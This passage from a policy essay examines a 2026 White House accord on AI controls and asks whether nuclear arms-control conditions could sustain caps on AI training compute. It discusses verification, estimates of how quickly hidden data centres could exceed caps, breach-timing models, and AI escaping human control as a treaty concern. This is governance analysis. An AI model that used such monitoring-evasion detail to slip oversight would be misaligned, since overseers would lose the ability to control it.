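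In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Amodei's call is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge, since a coordinated slowdown would not leave the company behind.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives who signed were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

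- Internal controls would monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team would check that these controls worked and that the company fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that managers acted on them.

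The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that, according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually, but the companies promised to take the steps whether or not the law required them.

The companies mostly control how their compliance is checked. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Outsiders may therefore learn of a failure only if the company or the auditor discloses it.

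Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at leading AI companies. The commission has long treated companies' false public promises as deception, so a company that signed the accord and ignored it could in principle face a case on those grounds, though nobody has tried this yet.

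Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, yet he asked the industry for much the same kind of promise as Biden had. Five of the six companies had already promised in 2023 to test their models with outside help. As with informal agreements between states, neither president needed a vote in the legislature for these promises. In June, Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a step in the opposite direction, towards letting companies police themselves.

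On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and report within 120 days. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks. The study is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

The accord itself set no dates, but on 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed some. The White House's statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), contains these:

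| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that monitor their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" but called the agreement nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, as the Seoul deadline did. The deadlines require less for the technical controls, which would do most to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. By the end of December the companies need only announce "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls,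 according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

Huang, who signed the accord, has already left his post. AsiaOne described him as Nvidia's former chief executive on 21 November, less than eight weeks after the signing. Nvidia still sent a representative to the 3 December meeting and agreed to the new dates with the others, but by then the accord had not yet required the company to do anything by a fixed date.

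## Which conditions of nuclear restraint exist for AI

Most AI promises since 2023 have concerned testing, reporting and human oversight. Rival governments have not yet agreed to limit how capable AI systems may become, which would be closer to what SALT II and the test ban did for nuclear weapons. The nuclear cases suggest six conditions that would help such a limit last without legal force:

- The limit is clear enough to count.
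- Each side can check it without the other's consent.
- Each side can see that its partner is holding back.
- Restraint costs little, or the forgone activity has a substitute.
- Someone at home other than the leader wants to keep the promise.
- There is time to respond to a breach.

None of these guarantees restraint, and some nuclear promises lasted without one or another of them.

### The argument over the nuclear comparison

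*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies could do harm on a global scale, have civilian and military uses, and matter to the rivalry between great powers. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead AI development, the software changes quickly, and governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is.

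Because of these differences, a government that promises to limit AI has to make private companies give up a valuable product, whereas Reagan could order the navy to scrap a submarine without losing the government any sales. A government also cannot easily forbid only the military uses of AI, because a model that finds security flaws in a bank's software can find them in a rival's networks. Once a company has released a trained model, anyone can copy it, which has no close parallel in the nuclear field.

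Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where they differ, because the comparison provides concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China might object to a limit on AI for the same reason. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that the conditions that sustained nuclear restraint would also work for AI, so each condition has to be checked separately.

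### Counting launchers and counting computation

SALT II's ceilings were precise enough that both governments knew the 131st bomber exceeded one of them. The test ban treaty's limit is less precise because the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion. The testing moratorium has still lasted more than thirty years, but the current accusations against Russia and China concern very small explosions, and it is unclear whether the treaty's limit covers those.

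The usual proposal for AI is to limit the computation used to train a model, measured in total arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would forbid training above a fixed total: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

Such a number is as exact as a launcher ceiling but harder to apply. A missile silo stays in place for years, but a training run may leave little behind except the company's records and the finished model. A company can divide a run between several sites or build on a model it trained earlier. Inspectors would therefore have to add up computation over months and decide how much of it belonged to the same model.

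SALT II's launcher ceilings let both sides add warheads. A cap on computing power has a similar gap, because better algorithms and training data produce a more capable model from the same computation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says that a cap would therefore not pause AI development, even one below what companies commonly use.

Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or try to limit the research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research, and acknowledges that this work could also help people evade the limits.

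### What outsiders could check

Satellites could count SALT II's launchers, and seismic stations can detect all but the smallest underground tests. Without such checks, a state can secretly violate even a treaty that is in force. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. New START offers some evidence that limits can hold without inspections, because the United States and Russia both said they would keep to its limits after inspections had stopped, and neither announced a breach before the treaty expired.

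Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem for AI into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines needed to produce them.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of verification. Satellites can reliably find an undisguised data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by its cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government actively hides its data centres, nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that around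 a million chips worldwide may have no traceable owner.

How much this matters depends on the cap. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to exceed each of three possible caps if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

| H100 chips | What an undisguised site looks like | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
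|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | A building with chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large data centre | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Governments could therefore be fairly confident that nobody was secretly breaking a cap of 10²⁷, at least with chips of this kind. They could have little confidence in a cap of 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed within a month. Their confidence would fall as better algorithms forced them to lower the cap. But the estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

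Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check this:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure a site's power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
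- national intelligence work

The last three need little preparation, but whistleblowing and interviews depend on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal they are. A government could probably circumvent the first three until engineers have done much more research. Intelligence work is the only method on the list that a government could clearly use without the other side's cooperation.

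An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), was more hopeful. It concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those governments had managed in arms control. Baker pointed out that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and that each had developed from a weaker one. But his conclusion depended on methods for inspecting chips securely without exposing secrets, and those methods still need much of the research that he and his colleagues called for in 2025.

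### Seeing the other side hold back

The Soviet Union withdrew old missiles as it deployed new ones, and American officials could follow this from outside the country. A country can keep its promise for a time without such evidence of restraint by others, as the United States did when it maintained its testing moratorium while France and China tested openly in the mid-1990s.

Restraint in AI would be difficult to see, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Two governments that capped training might both keep building data centres, and each would then see the other's capacity grow whether or not the other was complying. Measurements of a site's electricity use would reveal less if the site also did other computing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspections become much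 harder if a data centre is part of a military base, because inspectors might learn other secrets.

A government may not know what its own companies are doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, said that for the planned US–China safety channel, both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has reason to suspect that a cap is meant to keep it behind.

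### The cost of stopping and the search for a substitute

The testing moratorium lasted partly because the weapons laboratories found ways to maintain warheads without testing. But low cost was not enough to save SALT II. In November 1986, Reagan's advisers chose not to retire one more old submarine, even though retiring it would have saved money.

A strict limit on AI would be expensive. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. A cap on training would still let companies sell their existing models and improve new ones through better algorithms. This resembles the laboratories' use of computer models and subcritical experiments in place of testing, but those methods keep old warheads working, whereas better algorithms provide some of the progress that the cap is supposed to prevent. A cap that companies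 find easier to live with therefore probably restrains them less.

### Who else would defend a limit

Weapons laboratories helped sustain the testing moratorium, and Congress kept American forces near the SALT II ceilings after 1986. Institutions like these cannot always stop a determined leader. Reagan, for example, exceeded one of the SALT II limits weeks after Congress had urged him to stay within them.

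According to Finke, surveys suggest that the public in the United States and Britain might support limits on AI, but there is little data on opinion in most other countries. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also favoured slower development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

AI companies are less dependable supporters of restraint than the weapons laboratories. The laboratories can keep large budgets without testing, whereas AI companies make their money from products a cap would restrict. The companies might support a cap that bound their competitors equally, but they would have reason to abandon it if they thought a foreign rival was cheating.

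### Months instead of years

The US Navy sent its seventh Trident submarine to sea in 1985 and its eighth in May 1986. Each added launchers equal to 2 per cent of the ceiling of 1,200, so even if the United States had retired no launchers, Moscow would have had years to respond before the balance changed much. Fast detection matters less when a violator gains little from a breach, as in the repeated game. The testing moratorium has so far held despite American claims that Russia conducts very small tests in secret.

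AI capabilities have been changing much faster. One common measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this length doubles every 4.2 months for tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. At that pace, it would grow nearly fourfold in the eight months or so between those two Trident deployments. A model that can complete tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous. METR, which developed the measure, also warned in May 2026 that its tests were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

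*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the effect of a breach when two countries have paused work on more capable models. In its model, the weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's level. This is longer than the original lag because the weaker country learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less to learn from it as it catches up.

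In the model, however, both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A breach that began after one year would close the gap in only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would close it in 5.7 months. The leader would therefore have less time to respond the longer the pause lasted, even though neither country had broken the agreement and the gap between them looked the same.

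Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breach. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month, and the other side has *w* months to act, the chance of catching a breach in time is

1 − *e*^(−*mw*)

With the payoffs he chose, deterrence requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, which gives about a 32 per cent chance of detection, so *m* has to rise as *w* shrinks. Each country would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, because more monitoring would cost it more than the agreement was worth.

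| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Findings needed per month | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

In this example, the agreement can last almost 19 months. If the leader needed two months to restart its own work, the agreement could last only 11 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to nearly 32 months. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement would never be worthwhile.

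Gan presents these figures as an illustration and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He also acknowledges that in his model the leader would still reach the final level of capability first, after its planned pause. The shorter warning time is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself. The dates are less reliable than the general point that a later breach can succeed faster if governments limit training but let stocks of chips grow.

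### How an agreement to limit AI might end

In a July 2026 workshop paper, Finke considers when governments should relax such an agreement. He examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None listed the achievements that would end the whole treaty. They mostly explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke proposes a five-year cap on computing power. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the cap for another two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as an outside country acquiring enough chips to rival the leaders. Finke chose four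 months because that was the shortest time in which anyone had built a leading data centre.

Four months is also roughly how long AI task length has recently taken to double, so a member given such notice would have little time to negotiate. Finke recognises that the fixed term creates another problem, because developers who expected the cap to end could spend its last months preparing to expand.

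If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is a weak precedent because its members often broke it. The notice period would also mean little in an informal agreement, because a government could ignore it without breaking any law. The proposed organisation might matter more, since its staff would have a reason to defend the cap after the leaders who created it had gone.

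### A cap that changes hands

Suppose two rival governments issue matching statements, as Washington and Moscow did in 1977. Each says that its companies will not use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model as long as the other country's companies stay under the same limit. They create no inspection body, and neither legislature votes on the limit. A year later, one country has a new leader who dislikes the agreement.

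The cap would still be a clear number, but after a year of better algorithms, companies could train more capable models under it than they could when the leaders agreed to the limit. The new leader could argue that the cap had become useless. If the rival's models had improved quickly, the leader might also suspect cheating, and outsiders would find it hard to tell better algorithms from a secret training run.

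Satellites would still show the largest data centres, and a hidden site would still need about 100,000 H100 chips, or fewer newer chips, to break the cap within ten months. The new leader would have to rely on intelligence reports and the other side's word for what happened inside known data centres. A leader who already distrusted the rival could read ambiguous evidence as proof of a violation, much as Reagan did with disputed Soviet actions.

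The rival's promise would still hold, because it depends on what the new leader does and not on who holds office. Whether restraint still required little sacrifice would depend on the initial cap. If the cap was well above the largest training runs of the first year, companies would have given up little. By the second year they might be planning runs that exceeded it, just as the SALT II ceiling of 1,320 began to constrain the United States only after several years of deployments.

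Domestic support would probably be the weakest condition. Congress could pressure Reagan because it funded the bombers and submarines. AI companies pay for their own training, so a legislature that wanted to preserve the cap would need to pass a new law, probably against the leader's wishes. In Gan's example, the time to respond would also have fallen from 12 months to 8.6. That figure assumes a complete pause, so it is only a rough guide to a cap under which both sides keep improving their models.

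A new leader who was indifferent to the cap might leave it in place as long as it caused little inconvenience. One who wanted to end the cap would face fewer practical obstacles than a president who wanted to resume nuclear testing. An American underground test would take two to three years to prepare, whereas a company that already had enough chips could move them from serving customers to a larger training run.
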